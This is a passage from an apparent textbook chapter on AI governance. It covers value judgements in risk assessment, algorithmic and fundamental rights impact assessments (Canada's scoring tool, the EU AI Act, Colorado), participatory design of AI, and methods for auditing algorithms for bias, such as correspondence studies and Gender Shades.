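A recruiter might rate an unexplained rejection 2 out of 5 for severity because there are other jobs, while an applicant who has been out of work for a year might rate it 5. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people choose which dangers to fear partly according to the kind of group they belong to and the way of life they want to defend, so such differences are not just errors by badly informed people. Managers in a large firm may therefore accept hazards that members of a campaign group find intolerable, even when both have read the same figures.

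Critics object that this treats danger as a matter of taste. The objection has some force for likelihood, because whether the program drops unreadable files is a question of fact. It is weaker for severity and acceptability, because no measurement can settle how much a lost chance of work matters. A team made up only of the provider's staff will record one set of answers, and consulting applicants would at least bring out others.

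Organisations also tend to focus on risks to themselves. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that they had become preoccupied with risks to their own reputation. An employer's list of risks might include "discrimination lawsuit" and "bad press", while an applicant's would include "I lose a job I could have done". An applicant who never learns why she ranked low will not sue, so keeping the reasons secret lowers the employer's risk without lowering hers.

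NIST's framework covers harm to people and society, but it defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. It also acknowledges that the risk left after treatment falls directly on users and other affected people, so the party that decides what is tolerable is often not the one that suffers. One of the framework's options is to "transfer" a risk, but an employer can insure itself against lawsuits without making wrongful rejections any less likely. The draft European standard is clearer because it excludes risks to organisations from its scope. Fines and liability can turn harm to others into a risk for the organisation, but only if somebody detects the harm.

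### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose a tester finds that older applicants reach a program's top fifty slightly less often than younger ones. If the program treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. The tester would report no significant difference under the common threshold of one in twenty, but a possible harm under a threshold of one in ten. The looser threshold makes the test less likely to miss harms to applicants, but more likely to raise false alarms about the provider.

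The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no scientist can avoid this kind of choice. Accepting a hypothesis means deciding that the evidence for it is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

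Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything. The tester could report "one in twelve" and let the employer decide what to do. Reporting the probability is good practice, but it does not remove value judgements from her work. Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that researchers make them earlier, when they choose methods and classify unclear evidence. In studies of the chemical dioxin that she cited, pathologists disagreed about which of the same rat liver slides showed tumours. The tester of the ranking program faces similar borderline cases when she decides which past applicants were "qualified", and those decisions affect how many errors she counts.

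Article 9 requires a provider to set thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to change them after a bad result. The provider still chooses the thresholds. If it records its reasons, including which kind of error it was more concerned to avoid, an inspector can ask whether an applicant would have chosen the same thresholds.

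## Impact assessment

Impact assessment grew out of the idea that people affected by a project should hear about it beforehand and have a chance to object. Article 9, by contrast, does not require a provider to ask applicants what they think of its thresholds.

### From dams to algorithms

The US Congress put this idea into law with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. A federal agency planning a major project, such as a dam, must describe the project's environmental effects and the alternatives, publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. A court can halt the project if the agency skips a step, but the Act does not let the court forbid the project merely because it will do harm.

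Other fields copied the procedure. Canada, New Zealand and others began using privacy impact assessments in the 1990s. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should find out how they affect people's rights and consult those people.

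In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies. An agency would tell the public which automated systems it used or planned to buy, and publish its own assessment of each one. Outside researchers would get access to the systems, residents could comment, and anyone who thought the agency had ignored a serious problem could challenge it.

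Governments adopted the self-assessment more readily than the rest. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, reviewed more than 40 policies and found that most assessments in use had not involved affected communities in any substantial way. Agencies mainly used them internally and often did not publish them.

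Some officials had a different purpose from the start. In his proposal *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the Canadian government lawyer Corriveau presented the assessment partly as a way to earn public trust in AI. He cited a 2018 poll in which only 28% of Canadians accepted the use of AI to implement policies such as who may immigrate. An agency that wants trust has less reason to welcome objections than a campaign group that wants to stop a system.

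### How it differs from risk assessment

Suppose a city council wants to use the ranking program to fill posts in its call centre. Unlike a risk assessor, who would start from possible harms, an impact assessor would start from the people affected: applicants returning from a career break, applicants who use a screen reader, recruiters whose work will change, and residents who ring the call centre. She would compare each group's situation with and without the program, including gains such as a reply within two days instead of six weeks.

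She would also leave a record that people outside the council could read, ideally before the council signs the contract. A disability group could then point out someone she had overlooked. In practice the two methods overlap, because impact assessors often borrow ratings of likelihood and severity. The Canadian government describes its Algorithmic Impact Assessment as a "mandatory risk assessment tool".

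### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal institutions have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment since 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that they use to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. This includes systems based on hand-written rules as well as machine learning. The team responsible fills in an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, publishes the final version, and updates it when the system changes.

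The version described in May 2026 in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, effects on people with disabilities |
| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do, who built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
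| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, dignity, health, income, the environment, reversibility |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification |

These points add up to a raw impact score out of 169. Another 41 questions cover consultation and safeguards, for up to 77 points. If a project earns at least 80% of those points, the tool takes 15% off its raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: I (up to 25%), II (26–50%), III (51–75%) or IV (76% and above).

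The level then determines the team's duties. The government has amended the directive since 2023, when the main duties were these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | One expert, or a journal article | Two experts, or a journal article | As Level III |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other traits | None | Required | Required | Required |
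| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | As Level III |
| Human decision-maker | Not required | Not required | Makes the final decision | Makes the final decision |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with checks on completion |
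| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The discount can remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. A project with 90 raw points scores 53% and falls in Level III, where that requirement applies. If the team earns 62 points for safeguards, the score drops to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the project falls in Level II, where the system may make the final decision without a human.

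The scoring can also understate risk, because teams that do not know the answer to a question are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score, even on risk questions. The weights are debatable too. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would get 52 points from those questions and would need more than 30 points from other areas to reach Level III.

### Thirty points for sorting benefit claims

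Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, scored on an earlier version of the questionnaire, shows how the points add up for a system that handles unemployment benefits. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 such cases arise in a normal year. The department trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the cases where the model predicted no change, so that officers could focus on the others.

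The system scored 30 points, which put it in Level I. Eighteen points came from questions about data, including four for using personal information and four for connecting to other computer systems. The department answered "little to no impact" to all five questions about effects on rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests and the environment. Each of those answers added one point.

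The department's explanations are thin. It justified its answers on rights and on equality with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. In its answer on economic interests, it did identify a serious harm, that the model might mark a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more money. It reported that the model "accurately identifies" unchanged claims at a rate of 90%. If that means 90% of the claims marked as unchanged really are, then one in ten of those is wrong. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, which would not show how many people lose money.

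Officers check some of these claims at random and recalculate a benefit if the claimant asks. But Level I carries no duty to notify claimants, so few may know to ask. The department also consulted nobody outside the federal government and did not analyse its data for effects by gender and other traits, an analysis that was not compulsory at Level I.

### How many assessments, and who reads them

Departments were slow to comply. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper report that only one assessment existed, submitted by the Treasury Board. By August 2024, agencies had published 22, nearly half of them about immigration, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. IT departments often ran the early assessments, although the government advises using a team with several kinds of expertise.

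In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems. Most of them serve staff internally, and many make no decision about a client, so the difference between 22 and 409 does not prove that departments evaded the directive. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that the register describes the technology but mostly leaves out the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run it. They call the result "visibility without contestability".

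### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA) from some deployers of high-risk systems: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The city council would have to assess the ranking program, but a private employer that used it to fill a customer-service post would not, even though the Act classes hiring as high-risk.

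Under the 2024 text of Article 27, the deployer must describe:

1. how it will use the system in its own work;
2. for how long and how often;
3. which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific harms they risk, given what the provider has disclosed;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

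The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system, update it when something changes, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, including one by the provider, which saves work but could lead many councils to submit the same vendor's text. Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult the people affected, or to abandon a system if the assessment is unfavourable. Public authorities must enter a summary in an EU database, but banks and insurers have no such duty.

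On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the questions follow the structure of Article 27. Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission has also invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it.

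*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guide for researchers applying for EU funding, gives more detailed advice on method. It is not official legal guidance, though its method is meant to fit the Act. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how probable the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be and how hard it would be to undo. The assessor does not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

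Under Mantelero's method, an assessor might rate the council's ranking program as a high threat to equal treatment and a low threat to data protection. Careful handling of data cannot then make up for discrimination. Canada's tool adds everything into one score, so a low score in one area can offset a high one in another and keep the system's impact level down. Mantelero's ratings still depend on judgement, but readers can see which right each judgement concerns.

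Mantelero also explains why a data protection assessment is not enough. Such assessments are supposed to consider all of a person's rights, but he finds that in practice assessors pay limited attention to rights other than data protection. Some organisations will have to do both a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment, and DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines them in a single 64-page document.

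Dutch officials have already tried a similar method. Between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, government bodies applied a rights assessment developed at Utrecht University to 15 of their algorithms, according to the university's Centre for Digital Humanities. The pilot's report, from the Government of the Netherlands (2024), recommends more coordination when several municipalities use the same algorithm, and a clearer explanation of how the rights assessment relates to the other assessments officials have to do.

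### Postponement in Europe, repeal in Colorado

The FRIA was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved the date to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley reports that companies and member states had complained about the pace, and that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. The lack of standards is a better reason to delay the duties of providers, who need them to test their products, than those of a council that has to describe whom it will affect. Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the 2024 Act, that date applied to systems already on the market before the main deadline.

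Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required annual impact assessments from businesses that used high-risk AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education or finance, including the private employers that Article 27 leaves out. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators postponed the Act to 30 June 2026 after industry opposition, and that Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in April 2026. On 14 May a new law, SB 26-189, repealed and replaced the Act, with effect from 1 January 2027. The annual assessment duty therefore disappeared before any business had to comply with it.

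Three other instruments are in use or on offer:

- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. It covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, and includes consultation of the people affected, but states do not have to use it.
- ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard with voluntary guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, and how to document them.
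- The US government's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they use "high-impact" AI, though senior officials can grant waivers.

### Impacts on paper and harms in life

Social scientists have asked whether these procedures capture what happens to people. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that the people who design, carry out and review an assessment decide together what counts as an impact, rather than simply measuring something that already exists. They call this the *co-construction* of impacts. Organisations record and manage impacts as stand-ins for the harms that happen in people's lives, so an assessor can measure every impact on the form correctly and still miss a harm.

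Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software to sort visitor visa applications by complexity. The software can find that an applicant is eligible, but only an officer can refuse a visa. On this basis, IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), IRCC made the same argument about a similar system for work permits. It agreed that the stakes of work-permit decisions were very high, but argued that its tools caused no negative impacts because they could not refuse anyone.

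*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the visa assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants wrote about waiting. One reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Another, who was pregnant, wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that a second refusal would hurt their future chances. The form treated harm mainly as wrongful refusal, so delay hardly appeared in it. An outside reviewer had praised the software's decision rules as transparent, but applicants had to guess them from one another's stories.

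This supports Metcalf and colleagues, though not conclusively. Reddit users are not typical applicants, and only about 5% of the posts collected concerned visitor visas. The long waits may also come from staff shortages or policy, and the software may even have shortened them. But an assessor who had treated waiting as an impact would have had to investigate how the software affected it.

A second case is ArriveCAN, an app that travellers to Canada used during the pandemic. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021) for the app dealt with software that scanned proof of vaccination. In 2022 the app wrongly told thousands of vaccinated travellers to quarantine. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) drew lessons about testing before release, human intervention and quick correction. The assessment may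 have been accurate about the scanner, but it defined the system too narrowly to include the notices. What counts as an impact is co-constructed, however, and can be widened. Canada's current questionnaire also covers "equity-denied groups" and how well a system performs for people with different combinations of traits.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who also led the work on the five traps, is more concerned with the organisation that fills in the form. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he draws on sociologists' research into how American employers responded to civil rights law. Many set up offices and policies that looked like compliance, and judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance. Selbst expects technology firms to reshape impact assessments in the same way to suit their existing routines.

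He defends the assessments anyway, arguing that some firms will think about harm earlier than they otherwise would. More importantly, regulators know too little about how firms build AI systems to write good rules. Even a self-serving assessment shows what a firm considered, tested and rejected, so regulators can learn from it and demand more later.

The Canadian evidence fits his prediction, although it comes from government departments rather than firms. One department pasted in a paragraph about workload when the form asked about rights. *Canada should be transparent in how it uses AI to screen immigrants*, published in The Conversation, reports that IRCC had given feedback on the questionnaire's design before using it. The problem is also older than AI. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of assessments of all kinds, found that many were limited at best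 or missing for the policies that most needed them. It also warned that much of the research was dated and that critics were easier to find than defenders.

His defence also has some support. Outsiders can criticise the benefits and visa assessments in detail only because the departments had to publish them. During a review of the directive, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat officials heard calls for public participation and for open data on compliance, and listed the scoring as a topic for future reviews. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the work of an immigration lawyer who uses the published forms on behalf of clients. These examples show that a poor assessment can be useful to someone other than its author, though not that assessed systems treat people better than unassessed ones. An insurer's FRIA will be less useful in this way, since the insurer has to send it only to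 the supervising authority.

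## Involving the people affected

A disability group that reads a council's published impact assessment can object only to a plan that officials have already made. Many people who design assessments would consult such groups earlier, while the plan can still change. Critical theorists would go further and let the groups help decide what problem the council should solve.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of reason for involving the people affected. The *instrumental* reason is that participation leads to better results, because affected people know things that developers do not. Standpoint theorists make a similar claim. For example, an applicant who uses a screen reader can tell the council that its form times out before she reaches the end. The *normative* reason is that people should have a say in what affects them, even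 if they can tell the developers nothing new.

The two reasons can lead to different practices, because a company with only the instrumental reason can stop consulting people once it has learned enough to sell the product. Participatory design, for example, grew out of Scandinavian labour politics, where it was meant to even out power between workers and designers. Large American companies took it up in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology at lower cost. Birhane and colleagues (2022) note in *Power to the People?* that workers who helped with these designs did not need to benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

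### Arnstein's ladder

In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former official at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, described a ladder of eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over a decision. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to win people over or correct their attitudes. Arnstein regarded the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism. Citizens hold real power only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

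The algorithm registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki mainly inform the public. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, describes them as structured accounts of the systems each city uses. Residents can send feedback, but the registers give them no vote on whether the city keeps a system.

For its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic consulted about a thousand Americans, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Researchers then trained an experimental model on the results. The participants influenced the rules, but the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

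WeBuildAI (2019), a project with a charity that passes surplus food to local organisations, came closer to *sharing power*. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each trained a small model of their own priorities, and the models then voted on where a donation should go. Some Indigenous language projects are higher on the ladder because the community controls the licence for its own recordings and can refuse a developer.

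More participation is not always better. Delgado and colleagues use a similar scale, from consulting people to letting them own the project, but do not assume that every project should aim for ownership. An applicant, for example, may want a form that works but not want to help run the council's procurement.

### A workshop on medical images

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a participatory procedure in unusual detail. The institute designed it with the AI Lab of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), for a planned national collection of X-rays and other scans. Companies and researchers who wanted to train or test AI on the images would have to go through these steps:

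1. The developers describe the best and worst outcomes of their project, who might suffer harm and how they would prevent it. This takes three to five hours. A data access committee rejects careless answers.
2. The Lab recruits a panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public and pays them £20 to £30 an hour. It looks for a range of ages, incomes, ethnic backgrounds and health conditions, without trying to match the population statistically. A two-hour induction covers the image collection, what an algorithm is and what the panel will do.
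3. Eight to twelve panel members meet the developers for three hours. The developers have 20 minutes to explain in plain English what their system does, what data it needs and whom it will affect, then take questions for another 20.
4. The panel spends up to an hour listing possible effects, with an independent expert to help. The developers listen, and speak only if the facilitator asks them to. Panel members then vote with dots on which effects are most serious, most urgent or hardest to detect.
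5. The developers revise their assessment and say how they will deal with the panel's concerns. The panel has two to four weeks to comment, and can say whether it thinks the system should be allowed.
6. The committee grants or refuses access to the images.

According to the institute's user guide, the committee receives the developers' account of the workshop and a separate report from an NHS note-taker, which the panel has checked. If the two accounts differ significantly, the committee can send the developers back to do more work or refuse them the data. This is a strong safeguard because a company that leaves out an awkward complaint risks losing access to the data.

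The panel itself cannot refuse anyone. The committee would have at least eleven members and decide by majority, with about three seats for patients' and civil society groups. Arnstein would probably have called this placation, her term for giving citizens some seats but not enough to win a vote. The institute acknowledges that nothing guarantees a change in the design. Ideally, it would give participants direct power over design decisions and hold another workshop before the system went into use.

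Under an earlier draft, developers would have run their own workshops. Small firms told the institute they lacked the means, and one wondered why patients would want to talk to it. The institute also feared that developers would play down the panel's objections. It thought the organiser should be independent of both the developers and the NHS, but proposed that the NHS AI Lab run the workshops.

The cost is modest. The institute's estimates for recruiting, administering and paying a panel that reviews five projects add up to at most £27,700, or about £5,500 a project, excluding staff and venues. The total is probably too high, because it assumes that all thirty members attend all five workshops.

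There is little evidence of how the procedure works in practice. In 2022 the image collection was still a proposal. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, describes a trial with an existing database of COVID-19 chest scans but gives no results. The programme is complete, according to a notice on the page. The procedure is a useful model for anyone planning a workshop, but it is not proof that workshops make medical AI safer.

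### How far projects share decisions

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. They found mostly consultation:

| What happened in the project | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 |
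| Researchers asked for preferences or values, for example in surveys and interviews | 68 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its inputs or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
| Participants could decide against using AI | 0 |

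The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If a community had talked a team out of using AI, the team would have had no AI system to write about. The other figures are more informative, because teams that advertise their participatory methods probably share more decisions than most developers do.

The interviews help explain the pattern. Some researchers wanted to give participants more power, but deadlines, funding rules and managers' targets limited what they could do. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of participation, and argued that this was better than nothing. Another had started with the people who were easiest to contact and left out those the project was supposed to benefit.

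*RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how projects recruit participants, counted 24 papers that involved people who use a system to make decisions, but only 14 that involved the people the decisions are about. For the ranking program, that would mean consulting the recruiters more often than the applicants.

In Mushkani's more recent survey of 131 projects, communities led 39 and only 6 were public consultations. These results look more encouraging than those of Delgado and colleagues, but they do not show that developers have begun to share more power, because Mushkani left out projects in which participants had no documented way to influence decisions. That rule would have excluded many of the projects Delgado and colleagues studied. Half of Mushkani's projects were also in North America or Europe, partly because the searches were mainly in English and German.

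The surveys do agree that the public rarely helps build the model itself. Mushkani found that people took part in defining the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in 9. This matters less if people have already had a say in the system's purpose. In the ranking program, though, someone has to decide during development whether a gap between jobs lowers an applicant's score, and most applicants would have an opinion about that.

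### Participation as unpaid work or decoration

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which a company uses the language of participation to make a system look more legitimate than it is. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or correct a program's mistakes participate as workers, often without pay or credit. A company that calls them participants gets their labour and a good reputation without giving them any say in what it builds.

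Birhane and colleagues add that people participate only if they know they are doing so. By that standard, someone whose old posts end up in a training dataset without their knowledge has not participated in designing the system.

Sloane and colleagues want developers to keep involving people, but to recognise design participation as work, fit each consultation to its setting, and make any participation in the name of justice genuine and long-term. They also propose a database of failed attempts for others to learn from. Companies have little reason to contribute their own failures, so outsiders would probably have to collect them.

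Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence against the charge. *The Right to AI* (2025) compared nine participatory projects and found that participants reported trusting the algorithms more and understanding them better. But a company that involved people only for show would also hope for more trust. The paper also found that the projects shared knowledge more than power, so participants may have come to trust systems they could do little to change.

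### Models without a community

The council in the ranking example can find some people who have applied for its jobs, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to consult people about homework, legal advice, medical notes, hiring and uses that nobody has thought of yet. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes such models as "inherently context-less" and adds that the large companies behind them are not especially accountable to any one community.

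Many of the people affected never use the model. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) studies people whose connection to a system is indirect and often unclear. An illustrator whose pictures were in the training data might be one such person, and a developer that surveys only its customers would miss her.

One way around the problem is to have people vote on general rules, as in Anthropic's project. The participants can agree that a chatbot should be honest and fair, but they cannot foresee what that rule will mean when a recruiter in another country asks the chatbot to sort job applications. Consulting people about a particular use is easier. Applicants could discuss whether the council should let a chatbot summarise their applications, and what the summaries must not leave out. The council could then change how it used the chatbot, or stop using it, but it could not retrain the model.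 Some of the most important decisions would therefore stay with the company that developed the model, with which the applicants had no contact.

### Conditions for worthwhile participation

Defenders of participation accept much of this criticism and reply that organisations should do participation properly. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that people tend to experience participation as tokenistic when they join after others have fixed the objectives and the data, because it is then too late to change the basic choices. The council should therefore talk to applicants before it asks firms to bid for the contract. *Participatory AI* (2025) adds that AI systems keep changing as people use them, which is a reason to continue consulting after launch. Its five case studies illustrate this view but do not test it.

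Participation also takes money and skill. According to *The urban right to AI*, many projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and steady pay. Without these, a council will mostly hear from people who have free time and speak English well.

Participants' views must also be able to affect the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ethics and accountability in practice* defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must justify its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, and in which that party may face consequences. The NHS panel can question and judge the developers, but it relies on the committee to impose consequences. Many consultations have no such committee. Amsterdam, for example, trialled a program for detecting welfare fraud that its Participation Council had opposed.

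An organisation may still have good reasons to overrule the people it consults. Applicants, recruiters and residents may want different things, and a dozen people cannot speak for everyone who will apply. The normative reason for participation gives each group a claim to a say, but not a veto. If the council rejects the applicants' advice, it should at least tell them why.

Mushkani suggests a minimum record that would let outsiders check a claim of participation: at what stage people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they could influence, and how their views affected those decisions. The council might record that twelve people who had returned from career breaks met its staff twice before it invited bids, that they objected to scoring people on gaps between jobs, and that the council banned such scoring in the contract. A tester could then check whether the program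 complies with the ban.

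## Bias audits: designs and measures

A tester can check whether a ranking program penalises gaps between jobs by submitting the same application twice, once with a gap and once without, and comparing the scores. This test is a small version of the social science audit study, and auditors of AI systems have borrowed only parts of that method.

### Applications that differ only in a name

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the audit study to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination in their own towns. The groups had no civil rights statute to enforce, so they relied on persuasion and needed evidence to support it. In the 1970s, the US housing department sponsored large studies in which testers of different races looked for homes.

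No two live testers match in everything except race, and testers who know the purpose of a study may unintentionally behave differently. A *correspondence study* avoids both problems because the researchers send only paper. The study of commuting distance in Washington, D.C., and the most famous study of race in hiring both used this design.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked with people in Chicago that the names suggested the intended race.

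Employers invited 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names to interview, against 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. White names got 50% more invitations than Black names, which means Black names got a third fewer, not half as Vecchione and colleagues report. A white name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the invitation rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names. For Black names it rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase small enough to be chance.

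Since Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, only the names can explain the gap. They acknowledge that a name is an imperfect signal of race and that some employers may not have noticed the name. They also measured interview invitations, not job offers. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 such studies, only 13 of which followed applicants to a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the invitation.

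### What auditors of algorithms kept and dropped

A matched test detects what American lawyers call *disparate treatment*, in which the decision-maker takes race or sex itself into account. Many programs that make important decisions do not receive race or sex as an input, so most of their auditors look for *disparate impact*, in which a system applies the same rules to everyone but produces worse results for one group. They run real records through the program, keeping all the differences between people, and compare the results for each group.

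Vecchione and colleagues point out that this gives up the control that made the later social science studies convincing. If fewer women than men reach the top fifty, the provider can reply that the women had less experience. But race and sex affect which schools people attend and what jobs they have held, so an auditor who holds schooling and work history constant may remove much of the disadvantage before measuring it.

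Without a matched design, the result also depends on whose records the auditor used. O'Neil's company audited a hiring test sold by HireVue and reported no bias. Its report gave no details of the dataset, so readers could not tell whether the finding would hold for their own applicants.

Auditors of algorithms also mostly dropped the partnerships with local groups that early researchers had valued as much as the published results. But algorithm audits can more easily identify the source of discrimination, because each usually examines one named system. Many recent correspondence studies send each employer only one application, so they can measure discrimination in a labour market but cannot identify which employers are responsible.

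### Four ways to test a system

In a *scraping* audit, the auditor collects what a website shows to anyone who searches it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) searched three American résumé sites for 35 job titles in 20 cities and recorded the rank of about 855,000 candidates. They guessed each candidate's gender from the first name. Women ranked slightly lower than men with similar visible qualifications.

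A *sock-puppet* audit uses invented users, whom the auditor controls and can make identical except for one trait. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments of this sort and found that the sites did not use the gender suggested by a name, which ruled out one explanation for the gap their scraping had revealed.

An auditor can also act as a paying customer. Global Witness, a campaign group, bought job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. In France, Facebook showed the advertisement for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and the one for mechanics to women 6% of the time, according to Napolitano (2026), *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. Dutch and French equality bodies later ruled that the system discriminated. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that it shows advertisements to the people most likely to be interested.

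With *recruited users*, the auditor sees what happens to real people. The Markup, a news organisation, had a panel install a browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Europeans can also request their own data from a company and donate it to researchers. However, volunteers may be unusual, and they differ from one another in many ways. In 2019 an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was twenty times his wife's, and many others reported similar cases. New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple.

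In a *direct test*, the auditor runs a set of cases with known answers through the system. The results can depend on the system's settings. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, when the company recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that 80% was the default, so police forces would probably use it.

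### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) is the best-known direct test. At the time, light-skinned people made up 80% of one standard collection of photographs used to test face analysis software and 86% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face as male or female and, with a dermatologist's help, by skin type on a six-point scale. Then they ran the portraits through three commercial programs that classify faces by gender.

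| Company | Errors overall | Errors on darker-skinned women | Errors on lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

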